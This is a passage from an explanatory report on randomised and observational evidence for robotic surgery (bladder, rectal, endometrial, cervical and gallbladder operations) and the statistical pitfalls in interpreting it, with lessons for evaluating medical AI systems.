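Two trials with different aims compared robotic with open removal of the bladder for cancer. RAZOR (2018) was designed to show that robotic surgery was no worse than open surgery, and its main outcome was survival without the cancer progressing. *Robot-Assisted Radical Cystectomy with Intracorporeal Urinary Diversion* gives the two-year figure for the robotic group as 72%, which met the test for non-inferiority. *Optimizing surgical outcomes in bladder cancer patients undergoing radical cystectomy* gives three-year estimates of 68.4% with robotic surgery and 65.4% with open surgery, a difference that was not significant.

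The iROC trial (2022) randomised 338 patients at nine British hospitals to robotic or open surgery. Its main outcome was recovery, measured as the number of days a patient spent alive and out of hospital in the 90 days after surgery. *Cost-Effectiveness of Robot-Assisted Radical Cystectomy vs Open Radical Cystectomy* reports that the robotic group had 2.2 more such days (95% interval 0.5 to 3.9). This gain is modest, and the doctors who decided when to send patients home knew which operation each had had, so their expectations may have affected it. Those expectations less easily explain some of the secondary results. Blood clots affected 1.9% of the robotic group and 8.3% of the open group, and wound complications affected 5.6% and 16.0%. Cancer recurrence was similar in the two groups after a median of 18 months.

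The two trials tested different versions of the robotic operation. After removing a bladder, a surgeon has to build a new outlet for urine. In iROC the surgeons did this inside the body with the robot, while in RAZOR they did it outside the body. Neither trial's result automatically applies to the other version.

### Rectal cancer and the meaning of "no significant difference"

Surgeons had good reason to expect a robot to help with rectal cancer, because straight keyhole instruments are hard to manoeuvre deep in the pelvis. Sometimes a surgeon who starts with keyhole instruments has to switch to a long cut, which is called conversion to open surgery. According to *Essential Updates 2024–2026*, surgeons regarded the conversion rate as the most direct measure of whether the robot overcame this difficulty in manoeuvring.

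The main outcome in ROLARR (2017) was conversion to open surgery. The trial randomised 471 patients at 29 hospitals in ten countries to robotic or keyhole surgery. Each surgeon performed both, though their experience with the robot varied. Surgeons converted 19 of 236 robotic operations (8.1%) and 28 of 230 keyhole operations (12.2%). The difference was 4.1 percentage points in the robot's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.6 points in its favour to 1.4 points against it.

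Since that interval includes zero, ROLARR showed neither that the robot reduces conversions nor that it makes no difference. The data are compatible with the robot preventing nearly ten conversions per hundred operations, which would be most conversions, and with it causing one or two more.

ROLARR was too small to determine whether robotic surgery reduces conversions to open surgery. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 1,700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in the conversion rate from 12.2% to 8.1%. If those were the true rates, about seven in ten trials of ROLARR's size would have found no significant difference.

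Combining the data from several trials is better than counting how many found a significant difference, because small trials can miss a real benefit. Kawka and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 trials that compared conversion rates reported no significant difference. But they also warned that most of the trials were too small to detect differences in secondary outcomes, so robotic surgery could still lower the conversion rate.

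ROLARR would have shown non-inferiority if its researchers had agreed beforehand to tolerate two extra conversions per hundred operations, because the worst plausible figure was 1.4. Missing that margin would not have proved the robot inferior, though some readers draw that conclusion from such results. *Guidance on the Surgical Management of Rectal Cancer* describes how some articles misread two earlier trials that had failed to show that keyhole surgery was non-inferior to open surgery. Acuna and colleagues checked 71 articles that cited those trials, and 28.2% wrongly said the trials had proved keyhole surgery inferior.

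### How REAL found better cancer control

The REAL trial is the best evidence so far that a surgical robot can improve an outcome that matters greatly to patients. Eleven Chinese hospitals randomised 1,240 people with cancer in the middle or lower rectum to robotic or keyhole surgery between 2016 and 2020. The main outcome was whether cancer came back in or near the rectum within three years. Consultant360's *Robotic Surgery Lowers Locoregional Recurrence and Improves Functional Outcomes*, which summarises the long-term results published in June 2025, reports that cancer came back there in 1.6% of the robotic group (95% interval 0.6% to 2.6%) and 4.0% of the keyhole group (2.4% to 5.6%).

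*Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer* found that cancer returned at less than half the rate after robotic surgery, over a median follow-up of 43 months. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups, was 0.45 (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.92). The absolute difference was only 2.4 percentage points, or one fewer recurrence for about every 40 patients who have the robotic operation, and the intervals allow for anything from about one in 23 to one in 200.

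Other results also favoured robotic surgery. After three years, 87.2% of patients in the robotic group were alive and free of cancer, compared with 83.4% in the laparoscopic group. BJS Academy's *Robotic vs laparoscopic surgery for middle and low rectal cancer* (2025) gives a hazard ratio of 0.74 (0.56 to 0.98). Its earlier summary, *Robotic versus laparoscopic surgery for middle and low rectal cancer (REAL)* (2023), reports complications after surgery in 16.2% of the robotic group and 23.1% of the laparoscopic group. Urinary function was still better in the robotic group after a year. Overall survival was 94.7% with the robot and 93.0% without it. This difference was not significant, but so few patients had died by then that the trial could hardly have detected one that was.

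REAL also found significantly fewer conversions with the robot, 1.7% against 3.9%. This doesn't contradict ROLARR, as both trials are consistent with the robot roughly halving conversions. *Current Evidence in Robotic Colorectal Surgery* puts the risk of conversion with the robot at 0.66 times the risk without it in ROLARR (0.38 to 1.15) and 0.43 times in REAL (0.21 to 0.90), and the intervals largely overlap. *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer Surgery* attributes the difference in significance to REAL's larger size and its restriction to tumours lower in the rectum, where keyhole surgery is most difficult.

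The finding on cancer recurrence comes from a single trial, REAL. The trial was large, and recurrence was its planned main outcome, so the result was not picked out from dozens of measurements. But all its hospitals were in one country, and only about 30 patients had a local recurrence within three years. The other trials cannot confirm or refute the finding. ROLARR was not large enough to measure cancer outcomes well. COLRAR, a South Korean trial that stopped early because too few patients joined, randomised 295 people and found no significant difference in how completely surgeons removed the tissue around the rectum. *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* (2025) reports that in a trial of 347 people with very low tumours at a Shanghai hospital, complications were less common with the robot but long-term cancer results were similar.

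Pooling the trials does not help much yet. *Resection quality and oncologic outcomes after robotic versus laparoscopic total mesorectal excision*, a review restricted to randomised trials of surgery for middle and low rectal cancer, includes only four trials with 1,952 patients. Well over half of those patients were in REAL, so the combined result largely repeats REAL's. A second large trial in another country would be far more informative. As of September 2025, the major international guidelines had not changed their recommendations in response to REAL.

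### A small trial with a survival advantage

A Finnish trial shows why one positive result may not be enough. Between 2010 and 2013, Tampere University Hospital randomised 101 women with low-grade endometrial cancer (cancer of the womb lining) to robotic or keyhole surgery. Researchers followed 97 for at least ten years. Consultant360's *Robotic-Assisted Laparoscopy Shows Slight Survival Benefit in Endometrial Cancer* reports that 85.4% of the robotic group and 75.5% of the keyhole group were alive after ten years. The hazard ratio for death was 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.99.

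The estimated reduction in the death rate, about 60%, is based on very few deaths. With fewer than 50 women in each group, the reported percentages amount to about seven deaths in the robotic group and 12 in the comparison group. One more death in the robotic group would probably have pushed the confidence interval past 1, the value that means no difference. With so few deaths, the hazard ratio had to be about 0.4 or lower to be statistically significant. If the robot's true effect on survival is small, a trial of this size can find a significant benefit only by greatly exaggerating it.

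The rest of the report gives little reason to believe in the survival benefit. If robotic surgery saved lives by removing cancer more thoroughly, the cancer should have progressed in fewer women, but progression-free survival did not differ significantly. A much larger non-randomised comparison also found no difference in overall survival. The report calls for larger trials.

In the same trial, 18.2% of the robotic group and 4.1% of the keyhole group developed a hernia, in which tissue pushes out through one of the small surgical cuts. The interval for this result was also very wide, and the odds of a hernia could be anywhere from 1.1 to 27 times as high after robotic surgery. The evidence for this harm is about as good as the evidence for the survival benefit, so it would be sensible to treat both as leads for a larger trial, especially as the researchers compared several outcomes. If two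 methods are identical and researchers test five unrelated outcomes, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference.

Combining small trials can help, provided that each patient counts only once. *Robotic versus laparoscopic and open surgery for endometrial cancer* (De Angelis, Arseni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed randomised trials and found that surgeons converted 0.7% of robotic operations to open surgery and 8.4% of keyhole ones. Its tables show that this calculation includes the Finnish trial twice, because two papers reported it, and both entries list the same five conversions. Without the duplicate, the figures are one conversion in 92 robotic operations and seven in 94 keyhole ones. If the robot made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The robot may well reduce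 conversions in this operation, as it seems to in rectal surgery, but the evidence is weaker than the review suggests.

### Pancreatic surgery and an interval too wide to use

Removing the head of the pancreas is one of the riskiest abdominal operations, so it matters whether more patients die after robotic or open surgery. ReachMD's *Robotic Versus Open Pancreatoduodenectomy Shows Comparable Outcomes* (2026) describes a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of studies, that combined three randomised trials with four non-randomised ones. The odds of death within 90 days, the main outcome, were 1.07 times as high with the robot as with open surgery, and the researchers called mortality comparable.

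The 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 29.40, so the pooled data can't rule out that the robot reduces the odds of death by 96% or multiplies them by 29. Both extremes are implausible, but the estimate is too imprecise to justify the word "comparable".

Too few patients died within 90 days for studies of this size to compare death rates. In one of the randomised trials, with 161 patients at three Chinese hospitals, 1% of each group died, or about one patient in each. Pooled results on more easily measured outcomes were clearer, though mixed. Patients lost less blood with the robot, but their odds of readmission were 22% higher (interval 15% to 28%). The researchers recommended robotic surgery only at experienced centres that do many of these operations.

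### How the comparator and the outcome change the answer

The table sets the findings out by what the researchers measured and what they compared the robot with.

| Outcome | Robotic against open surgery | Robotic against keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Blood loss | Much lower: 250 ml against 720 ml in the Brazilian prostate trial | Slightly higher: 250 ml against 210 ml in LAP-01 |
| Time in hospital | Shorter: 1.5 days against 3.2 in the Brisbane prostate trial | No significant difference in 27 of 32 trials |
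| Bladder control after prostate removal | About the same in Brisbane, better in Brazil | Better at 3 months in LAP-01, no significant difference at 12 |
| Cancer recurrence | No clear difference in iROC | Lower in REAL |
| Overall survival | No clear difference in RAZOR | No clear difference in REAL, higher in the small Finnish trial |

A hospital could truthfully claim that men lose far less blood in robotic prostate removal than in open surgery, but not that they lose far less than in keyhole surgery. Keyhole surgery avoids the long cut with or without a robot, and Coughlin and colleagues concluded that the robot's benefits over open surgery were "largely related to its minimally invasive nature". Trials against open surgery are therefore weak evidence for buying a robot if a hospital already offers good keyhole surgery.

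A large gain on one outcome may not carry over to others. In the Brisbane trial, the robotic group lost an average of 443 ml of blood and the open group 1,338 ml. But men in both groups went back to work after about six weeks, according to BJU International, and their urinary and sexual function was the same. An easier recovery also does not guarantee that the cancer stays away. The LACC trial in cervical cancer found that survival was worse after keyhole or robotic surgery than after open surgery.

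Robotic surgery has shown its clearest advantages over keyhole surgery in cramped parts of the body, where jointed instruments ought to help. The REAL trial is one example. *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* describes another, in 203 people with cancer of the gullet. Six months after surgery, the nerve that controls the voice box was permanently paralysed in 5.8% of the robotic group and 20% of the keyhole group. A trial of groin hernia repair, a simpler operation, found no significant difference in pain, quality of life or recurrence. That trial had only 102 patients, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but its results don't justify the cost of a robot.

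### What this implies for claims about AI

REAL supports the claim that cancer of the middle or lower rectum comes back less often within three years after robotic surgery than after keyhole surgery, at least in hospitals like those in the trial. No trial could show that robotic surgery is better than conventional surgery in general. Similarly, a trial showing that an AI system detects more breast cancers than one radiologist does would not show that it detects more than two radiologists working together, or that fewer women would die of breast cancer.

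The trials of robotic surgery also show the risk of deciding too early. In 2017, it would have been a mistake to conclude that robots had no advantage in rectal cancer just because ROLARR had not shown one, and REAL suggests that this conclusion was probably false. But the people who promised better cancer control in the robot's early years were still wrong to do so, because they had no good evidence for it at the time, and for most operations there still isn't any.

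REAL's main result arrived 25 years after the da Vinci reached the market and nine years after the trial enrolled its first patient. Few AI models stay in use anywhere near that long. AI researchers can avoid ROLARR's problem, because a large hospital network could randomly assign thousands of cases to be read with or without an AI system within weeks. But if they wait three years to count cancer recurrences, hospitals will usually have replaced the model by then. A trial that reports within a month has to rely on a surrogate outcome instead.

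## Where observational studies misled and where they helped

Randomised trials of robotic surgery are usually small and slow. An analyst with billing records can compare a million operations in a few months, including operations by surgeons who would never join a trial. But in an observational study, doctors chose who got the robot, so the analyst has to separate the robot's effects from the effects of those choices. Early attempts to do this gave false reassurance about surgery for cervical cancer, though observational data probably revealed a harm in gallbladder surgery that no trial had been large enough to find.

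### How analysts try to remove confounding

In the earlier invented example, a hospital group's new machine seemed to prevent complications only because surgeons had used it mostly on healthier patients. They used it on 800 healthy patients (4% risk) and 200 frail ones (16% risk), and operated without it on 400 healthy patients and 600 frail ones.

An analyst who uses **matching** pairs each patient who had the machine with a similar patient who didn't, and drops anyone left without a partner. These records yield 400 healthy pairs and 200 frail ones. Each group then has 48 complications among 600 patients, so the machine no longer shows an advantage.

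Real patients differ in dozens of ways, so researchers often match them on a propensity score, the estimated chance that a patient with given characteristics would get the new treatment. They can also use the score to weight patients instead of dropping them. Few frail patients in the example had the machine, so each one who did counts for more. After weighting, both methods have a complication rate of 8.8%.

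**Regression** fits an equation that predicts the result from the treatment and the patient's characteristics together. A simple version is

risk = a + b × machine + c × frailty

where "machine" and "frailty" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The equation that fits these records has a = 4%, b = 0 and c = 12%. The machine's estimated effect is b, which is zero.

Matching, weighting and regression all assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the result. They also need comparable patients in both groups. If no frail patient had ever had the machine, the frail patients who went without it would have no match, and a regression would have to extrapolate from the healthy ones.

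When analysts suspect that the records leave out something important, they may look for an **instrumental variable**. This is something that steers patients towards one treatment but has no other connection with the result. Suppose surgeons in the north use the machine for 20% of operations and surgeons in the south for 60%, only because the sales team went south first. If the machine makes no difference and the patients are alike, both regions will have the same overall complication rate, whichever patients the surgeons picked. Now suppose the rate is 8.0% in the north and 8.4% in the south. The estimated effect of the machine is

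(8.4 − 8.0) ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 1 extra complication per 100 patients

This estimate applies to patients whose treatment depended on where they lived, and it assumes that region affects complications only through the choice of machine. If southern hospitals are also short of nurses, the analyst will wrongly blame the machine for complications caused by the shortage. Analysts can check whether patients in the two regions are similar, but only in the characteristics that were recorded.

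### How the early studies of cervical cancer surgery misled

Many women with early cervical cancer have a radical hysterectomy, in which a surgeon removes the womb, the cervix and some surrounding tissue. Surgeons increasingly did this by minimally invasive (keyhole) surgery, with or without a robot. Observational studies had suggested that women recovered faster than after open surgery and survived as long. Pedro Ramirez, who led the trial that tested this, recalled in The Cancer Letter's *Ramirez* that many women referred for the trial asked for the minimally invasive operation because their own doctors had said it was better.

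The LACC trial randomised 631 women at 33 centres between 2008 and 2017, according to The ASCO Post's *Phase III Trial of Minimally Invasive vs Open Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy*. It was designed to show that minimally invasive surgery was no worse than open surgery at keeping women alive and free of cancer. The first results were so bad that the trial stopped early. MDedge reported that 86.0% of the minimally invasive group and 96.5% of the open group were alive and free of cancer at 4.5 years. Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues (2018), in *Minimally invasive versus abdominal radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer*, put the hazard ratio for death with minimally invasive surgery at 6.0, with a very wide interval from 1.8 to 20.3.

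The final analysis followed the women for the full 4.5 years. Houston Methodist's *Pivotal cervical cancer study finds open surgery superior to minimally invasive techniques* reports overall survival of 90.6% after minimally invasive surgery and 96.2% after open surgery, or about one extra death for every 18 women who had minimally invasive surgery. Disease-free survival was 85% and 96%, respectively.

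The earlier studies missed this partly because many were small. If LACC's final survival rates are right, a study with 100 women in each group would find a significant difference in deaths only about a third of the time. Surgeons also tended to choose minimally invasive surgery for women with smaller tumours, who were likely to do well anyway.

A better observational study, published alongside LACC in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reached the same conclusion. Melamed and colleagues (2018), in *Survival after minimally invasive radical hysterectomy for early-stage cervical cancer*, used American cancer records on 2,461 women. The women who had minimally invasive surgery had smaller, lower-grade tumours. After weighting to correct for such differences, Melamed and colleagues estimated that 9.1% of the minimally invasive group and 5.3% of the open surgery group died within four years.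 They also found that four-year survival had been steady until 2006 and began to fall as surgeons adopted the new method. Tumour size could confound the comparison between the groups but could not easily confound the trend over time, so the agreement between the two results is persuasive.

An observational study with enough women, good records of their tumours and several years of follow-up could have revealed this danger. The randomised trial, LACC, was still valuable, because without it readers would have had little reason to believe Melamed and colleagues over the many studies that disagreed with them.

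Some critics of LACC doubted the surgeons' skill, since each centre had to submit only ten earlier minimally invasive cases and two videos to qualify. Others pointed to the open group's unusually good results. *LACC Trial*, the final analysis, says that the researchers had planned for disease-free survival of 90%, well below the open group's 96%. Chance good results in the open group would exaggerate the gap, but they can't explain why the minimally invasive group fell short of 90%. Trials that stop early also tend to overstate effects, and the estimated increase in the risk of death did shrink from sixfold to about threefold with longer follow-up.

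The most relevant objection for surgical robots is that only 15.6% of the minimally invasive operations in LACC, about 45, were robotic. The data from Melamed and colleagues partly fill this gap, because about four in five of their minimally invasive operations used a robot.

Two later trials, RACC in Sweden and ROCC in the United States, were designed to compare robotic with open surgery directly. Their planned enrolments were 768 and 840 women. ROCC also tests a possible explanation for the deaths. Many surgeons in LACC moved the womb with an instrument inserted through the cervix, which might have spread cancer cells. ROCC's surgeons are not allowed to use that instrument and must seal off the tumour before removing it. Both trials need years of follow-up because the cancer can take that long to return.

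### Bile duct injuries in gallbladder surgery

The most feared mistake in gallbladder removal is injuring the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. A serious injury means another major operation and can shorten the patient's life. Such injuries are rare, so a trial would need roughly 23,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the injury rate from 0.2% to 0.4%.

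*Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Kalata, Thumma and colleagues, 2023) looked for this harm in the billing records of Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older people. It compared 25,084 robotic operations with about a million keyhole ones between 2010 and 2019, and counted injuries that needed surgical repair within a year. After adjustment by regression, the rates were 0.7% with the robot and 0.2% without it, a difference of about one extra serious injury for every 200 robotic operations. The overall complication rate was the same.

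Confounding could have biased this comparison in either direction, because surgeons might practise with the robot on easy cases or save it for hard ones. The robotic patients had slightly more chronic illnesses, but their operations were more often planned in advance and their gallbladders were less often inflamed. Kalata and colleagues therefore also used an instrumental variable, the share of gallbladder operations in the patient's region that surgeons had done with a robot in the previous year. This analysis gave injury rates of 0.4% with the robot and 0.2% without it, and a relative risk of 1.88 (95% interval 1.14 to 2.63), compared with 3.16 from regression.

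The lower estimate is more believable. In the regression results, planned operations had more bile duct injuries than urgent ones (0.5% against 0.2% for keyhole surgery), although urgent cases are usually harder. Some of the "injuries" in planned cases may have been other bile duct problems that hospitals coded the same way, and a larger share of robotic operations were planned. Among urgent cases alone, the relative risk was 1.87, almost the same as in the instrumental-variable analysis.

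Kalata and colleagues acknowledged that billing records do not show how inflamed a gallbladder was or whether the surgeon switched to open surgery. The missing data on switches could make keyhole surgery look safer than it was compared with robotic surgery. If a hospital billed a difficult keyhole operation as open after the surgeon switched, any injury would be left out of the keyhole total. This would affect the robotic total less, because surgeons switch to open surgery less often during robotic operations.

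Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, tested whether sicker patients explained the gap. They used Medicare records from 2010 to 2021, so many of the patients were probably the same, and so were several of the researchers. They divided patients into three groups by predicted risk. The figures for complications of any kind show confounding by indication in real data, this time to the robot's disadvantage:

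| Patients with any complication | Robotic | Keyhole |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| Medium risk | 16.2% | 18.8% |
| High risk | 52.1% | 53.0% |
| All patients | 28.8% | 25.9% |

The robot looks worse overall but not in any of the three risk groups. The rates imply that about 42% of the robotic patients were high-risk, compared with a third of the keyhole patients. However, the data available for the risk score included length of hospital stay, which a surgical mistake can prolong. If the final score used it, some patients may have counted as high-risk because the operation had harmed them, and comparing patients within the same risk group would then hide part of that harm.

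Bile duct injuries did not follow this pattern and were about three times as common with the robot in every risk group. But the three ratios were 3.14, 3.13 and 3.11, and with only about 80 robotic injuries, chance should have made them differ more. They probably come from one equation that assumed the same ratio for everyone. If so, the study is good evidence of an overall gap but little evidence that the gap is equally large for low-risk and high-risk patients.

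A more useful replication, summarised in Feedbagel's *Study*, covers later years and nearly 380,000 Medicare patients. The risk of an injury needing repair was more than twice as high with the robot. Surgeons' use of the robot rose from 9.2% of cases in 2020 to 22.4% in 2023. The 2026 meta-analysis *Comparative effectiveness, safety, and cost of laparoscopic versus robotic minimally invasive cholecystectomy* adds no evidence on this point. Its "pooled" injury rates and confidence interval are identical to those of Mullens and colleagues, so treating it as separate confirmation would count the same patients twice.

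Other studies disagree with the Medicare ones. A study of 23,513 patients at the Mayo Clinic, summarised in the American College of Surgeons' *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases* (2026), found injuries in 0.65% of robotic operations and 1.02% of keyhole ones. It included data the Medicare studies lacked, such as grades of inflammation and each surgeon's experience. *Management of Iatrogenic Bile-Duct Injury After Cholecystectomy, 1995–2025* cites a matched comparison of urgent cases with almost equal rates, 0.37% and 0.39%. STITCHES's *Robotic cholecystectomy linked to fewer bile duct injuries in Texas data* (2026) reports that injuries were less common with the robot. But there were only 20 injuries in 32,740 cases, which works out at about three robotic and 17 keyhole, and nobody had adjusted the rates for differences between patients.

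The studies counted injuries differently. The Texas figures include only injuries that doctors noticed before the patient first went home, while Kalata and colleagues counted repairs up to a year after surgery. The Mayo study's injury rate for keyhole surgery is about five times the Medicare rate, so it almost certainly includes milder injuries.

The surgeons also differed. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* reports that 87% of the surgeons in Medicare records from 2010 to 2019 had done fewer than ten robotic gallbladder removals on the patients in those records. *Robotic cholecystectomy benefits high-risk and higher-BMI patients but costs more* (Painter, 2026) describes a study limited to surgeons proficient in both methods. These surgeons had fewer serious complications with the robot only in difficult cases and heavier patients.

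These results can all be roughly right. Judging by the Medicare studies, the injury rate among older patients probably about doubled as thousands of surgeons took up the robot. The Mayo study suggests that experienced surgeons in a good hospital system can avoid the extra injuries. A patient choosing a surgeon needs to know whether that surgeon is one of them, which can't be learned from the national average.

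### COMPARE and the manufacturer's role in research

*The COMPARE Study* (Ricciardi, Seshadri-Kreaden and colleagues, 2025) is the largest summary of robotic cancer surgery. It pooled 34 randomised trials, 74 prospective studies (which followed patients forward without random assignment) and 122 database studies, covering seven cancer operations and nearly 1.2 million robotic cases. The researchers concluded that the da Vinci robot "confers benefits across oncological procedures and study designs".

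Their breakdown by study type supports this for some outcomes but not others. The table gives odds ratios for robotic versus keyhole surgery, with 95% intervals. A ratio below 1 favours robotic surgery.

| Outcome | Randomised trials | Prospective studies | Database studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion to open surgery | 0.54 (0.38 to 0.75) | 0.56 (0.39 to 0.78) | 0.43 (0.38 to 0.48) |
| Complications within 30 days | 0.85 (0.73 to 0.99) | 0.81 (0.67 to 0.97) | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.99) |
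| Readmission within 30 days | 1.03 (0.67 to 1.58) | 0.86 (0.37 to 2.03) | 0.90 (0.82 to 0.99) |
| Death within 30 days | 0.62 (0.26 to 1.47) | 0.65 (0.20 to 2.11) | 0.84 (0.74 to 0.96) |

The evidence on conversions is strong because studies with different weaknesses agree and the trials alone show a clear effect. The trials also favour the robot on complications, though only just. The claim that fewer patients die depends on the databases. The trials don't contradict it, but they included too few deaths to confirm it.

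Randomised trials supplied just over 1% of the robotic patients in the analysis of deaths, so the pooled figure essentially comes from the databases. Its narrow interval can give false confidence. Adding patients reduces the effect of chance, but if surgeons use the robot on healthier patients, a larger database gives a more precise estimate with the same bias. Database studies found 45% lower odds of death with the robot than with open surgery, but bias is a particular worry in that comparison because surgeons often choose open surgery for the patients with the most difficult tumours.

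COMPARE also covers only the first 30 days. It includes hysterectomy for cervical cancer, but the deaths that LACC found came later, so COMPARE could have reported an operation as safer even if more women later died of cancer. Ricciardi and colleagues say their findings may not extend to long-term cancer outcomes.

Four of COMPARE's eight authors, including both people who judged the quality of the studies, work for Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci. Such judgements involve discretion, and someone else could easily have made them. The authors did disclose their employer and publish the breakdown that shows where the evidence is weak.

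Intuitive's involvement is harder to set aside in Abou Assali, Li and colleagues (2025), *Robotic Care Outcomes Project (ROBOCOP) for elective cholecystectomy*. Some of its authors work for Intuitive, and the data came from the company's own database, which hospitals choose to join and supply under a non-disclosure agreement. The database recorded no bile duct injuries in 23,684 robotic operations and 15 in 93,087 keyhole ones. After weighting, the study reports an odds ratio of 0.00, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.00, which would mean that the robot makes the injury impossible. Fifteen injuries are too few to show that. If the two methods were equally safe, there would still be about a 3% chance of all 15 falling in the keyhole group. The keyhole rate was also less than a tenth of the Medicare rate. Younger patients and planned operations may explain some of that difference, but the database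 probably missed many injuries.

Industry funding may lead studies to more favourable conclusions. Salem, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating safety and quality of robotic-assisted gastric cancer surgery*, reviewed 90 studies of stomach cancer, only three of them randomised. They identified industry funding as one source of the differences between studies' results and recommended limiting industry involvement. But only 7% of the studies, or about six, had industry support, too few to say much about the size of any effect. Industry funding also does not guarantee a result that favours the funder. Medtronic, which sells instruments for keyhole surgery, helped to fund LACC, according to The ASCO Post's *Hysterectomy in early stage cervical cancer*.

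Some people who write professional guidance also have ties to the manufacturer. Porter, Jorge and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a white paper for an American surgical society, call the evidence mixed and want better training. Several of them disclose payments from or work for Intuitive. Their paper is still quite critical, and cites a review of 50 public videos of robotic gallbladder removal in which only four surgeons properly completed a standard safety check before cutting. A tie to the manufacturer is a reason to check a study's design and data, but it does not refute the findings.

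### The same biases in studies of AI

Observational claims about AI systems are likely to suffer from the same problems. Suppose a hospital sends most of its easy scans to an AI system and most of its hard ones to radiologists. The AI misreads 2% of easy scans and 15% of hard ones, while the radiologists misread 1% and 10%. If the AI reads 900 easy scans and 100 hard ones, it misreads 33 of the 1,000. If the radiologists read 300 easy scans and 700 hard ones, they misread 73. The hospital could truthfully report that the AI makes less than half as many errors as its radiologists, even though the AI is worse at both kinds of scan.

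Routing like this is often sensible, since a hospital should start a new system on easy work. It misleads only when someone uses the results to compare the AI with people. To compare their accuracy fairly, the hospital can run the AI silently on every scan, including those that go to radiologists. The hospital also has to establish the right answer for every scan, or at least for a random sample. If it follows up only the scans that a radiologist found suspicious, it will never learn about the cancers that only the AI noticed.

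Before-and-after comparisons have a different flaw, which is that an improvement may have causes other than the new tool. In the Medicare data, the rate of serious bile duct injury in keyhole surgery done without a robot fell from about 0.3% to 0.1% between 2010 and 2019. A hospital that had bought almost any new device in 2010 could have pointed to a similar fall and credited the device. Likewise, if a hospital's diagnostic errors drop in the year after it installs an AI system, the cause may be new staff, a training course or a trend that had already begun.

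A better method is to compare the change in hospitals that installed the system with the change in hospitals that did not. If the error rate falls by three percentage points in hospitals with the AI and by two in the others, the estimated benefit is one point. This assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the AI, which is doubtful when hospitals choose whether to adopt it. Early adopters may have more money, more specialists, or managers who are already working to reduce errors.

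A hospital network can avoid most of this by randomizing the order in which its hospitals get the system. Every hospital eventually gets it, and for a few months the ones still waiting serve as a fair comparison. Surgical robots were too expensive and too slow to install for many networks to do this, but a network can often switch on AI software at one hospital and leave it off at the next.

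## Learning curves, changing versions and loss of skill

A hospital network that randomises the order in which its hospitals get an AI system can still test the system too early, while staff are learning to use it. Researchers had the same problem when they tested surgical robots. Results change as a person or team gains experience with a technique, which is called a learning curve, so a comparison of two techniques depends on how much practice the users have had with each.

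### How researchers measure a learning curve

The simplest method is to plot each result against its case number, starting with the surgeon's first operation. Single results vary a lot, so researchers usually average them in blocks or fit a smooth curve. Another method is the cumulative sum chart, which adds up how far each result lies from a reference value:

Sₙ = (x₁ − r) + (x₂ − r) + … + (xₙ − r)

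For operating time, x is the length of each operation and r is often the surgeon's own average. The line rises while the surgeon is slower than that average and falls when the surgeon is faster. For complications, x is 1 if the patient had one and 0 if not, and r is the rate that the hospital considers acceptable. Here are ten invented cases, with an average time of 250 minutes and an acceptable complication rate of 20%:

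| Case | Minutes | Cumulative sum, time | Complication | Cumulative sum, complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 50 | No | −0.2 |
| 2 | 290 | 90 | Yes | 0.6 |
| 3 | 280 | 120 | No | 0.4 |
| 4 | 270 | 140 | Yes | 1.2 |
| 5 | 250 | 140 | No | 1.0 |
| 6 | 230 | 120 | No | 0.8 |
| 7 | 220 | 90 | Yes | 1.6 |
| 8 | 220 | 60 | No | 1.4 |
| 9 | 220 | 30 | No | 1.2 |
| 10 | 220 | 0 | No | 1.0 |

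The sum for time peaks at cases 4 and 5. The peak marks the point where the surgeon becomes faster than their own average, which can happen before learning ends. In this example, the operations keep getting shorter until case 7. A surgeon who improved but was still poor would produce a peak too.

The complication count is much less informative. This surgeon had complications in three of ten cases, but a surgeon with an acceptable true rate of 20% would have three or more about a third of the time. Ten cases can therefore be enough to show that operating time is levelling off, but too few to show whether patients are doing any better.

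*Learning Curve of Da Vinci Xi Robotic Low Anterior Resection* used a cumulative sum to divide one surgeon's 95 rectal cancer operations into learning phases. Patients were similar in age, weight and tumour stage across the phases. Checking this matters because a surgeon who takes on harder cases with experience may seem not to improve.

### How long patients' results take to improve

An Australian surgeon who had already done 3,000 open prostate removals began using a robot as well. *Superior quality of life and improved surgical margins are achievable* (Thompson, Egger and colleagues, 2014) followed 1,552 of the surgeon's patients, 866 of whom had the robotic operation. The robotic results were worse at first. Results for sexual function became better than with open surgery after the surgeon had done 99 robotic operations, and levelled off only after 600 to 700. Results for early bladder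 control became better after 182 operations and levelled off after 700 to 800.

The surgeon also had to relearn how to remove the whole tumour. For cancers confined to the prostate, the odds of leaving cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue were higher with the robot than with open surgery until case 108, and 55% lower by the last case. For cancers that had spread beyond the prostate, the robot never showed a clear advantage. In a follow-up with 2,206 men, Thompson, Egger and colleagues (2018), in *Superior biochemical recurrence and long-term quality-of-life outcomes are achievable*, found a similar pattern in recurrence measured by blood tests. The risk was higher with the robot at first, improved after 191 robotic operations and was 35% lower than with open surgery by the last one.

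These studies followed only one surgeon and did not assign patients at random. The turning points come from fitted curves, so "99" is more precise than the data justify. But a surgeon who does 20 robotic prostate removals a year would need about five years to reach 99 operations and about nine to reach 182. Thompson and colleagues concluded that learning to use the robot had been worthwhile for this surgeon but might not be for one who operates rarely or is close to retirement.

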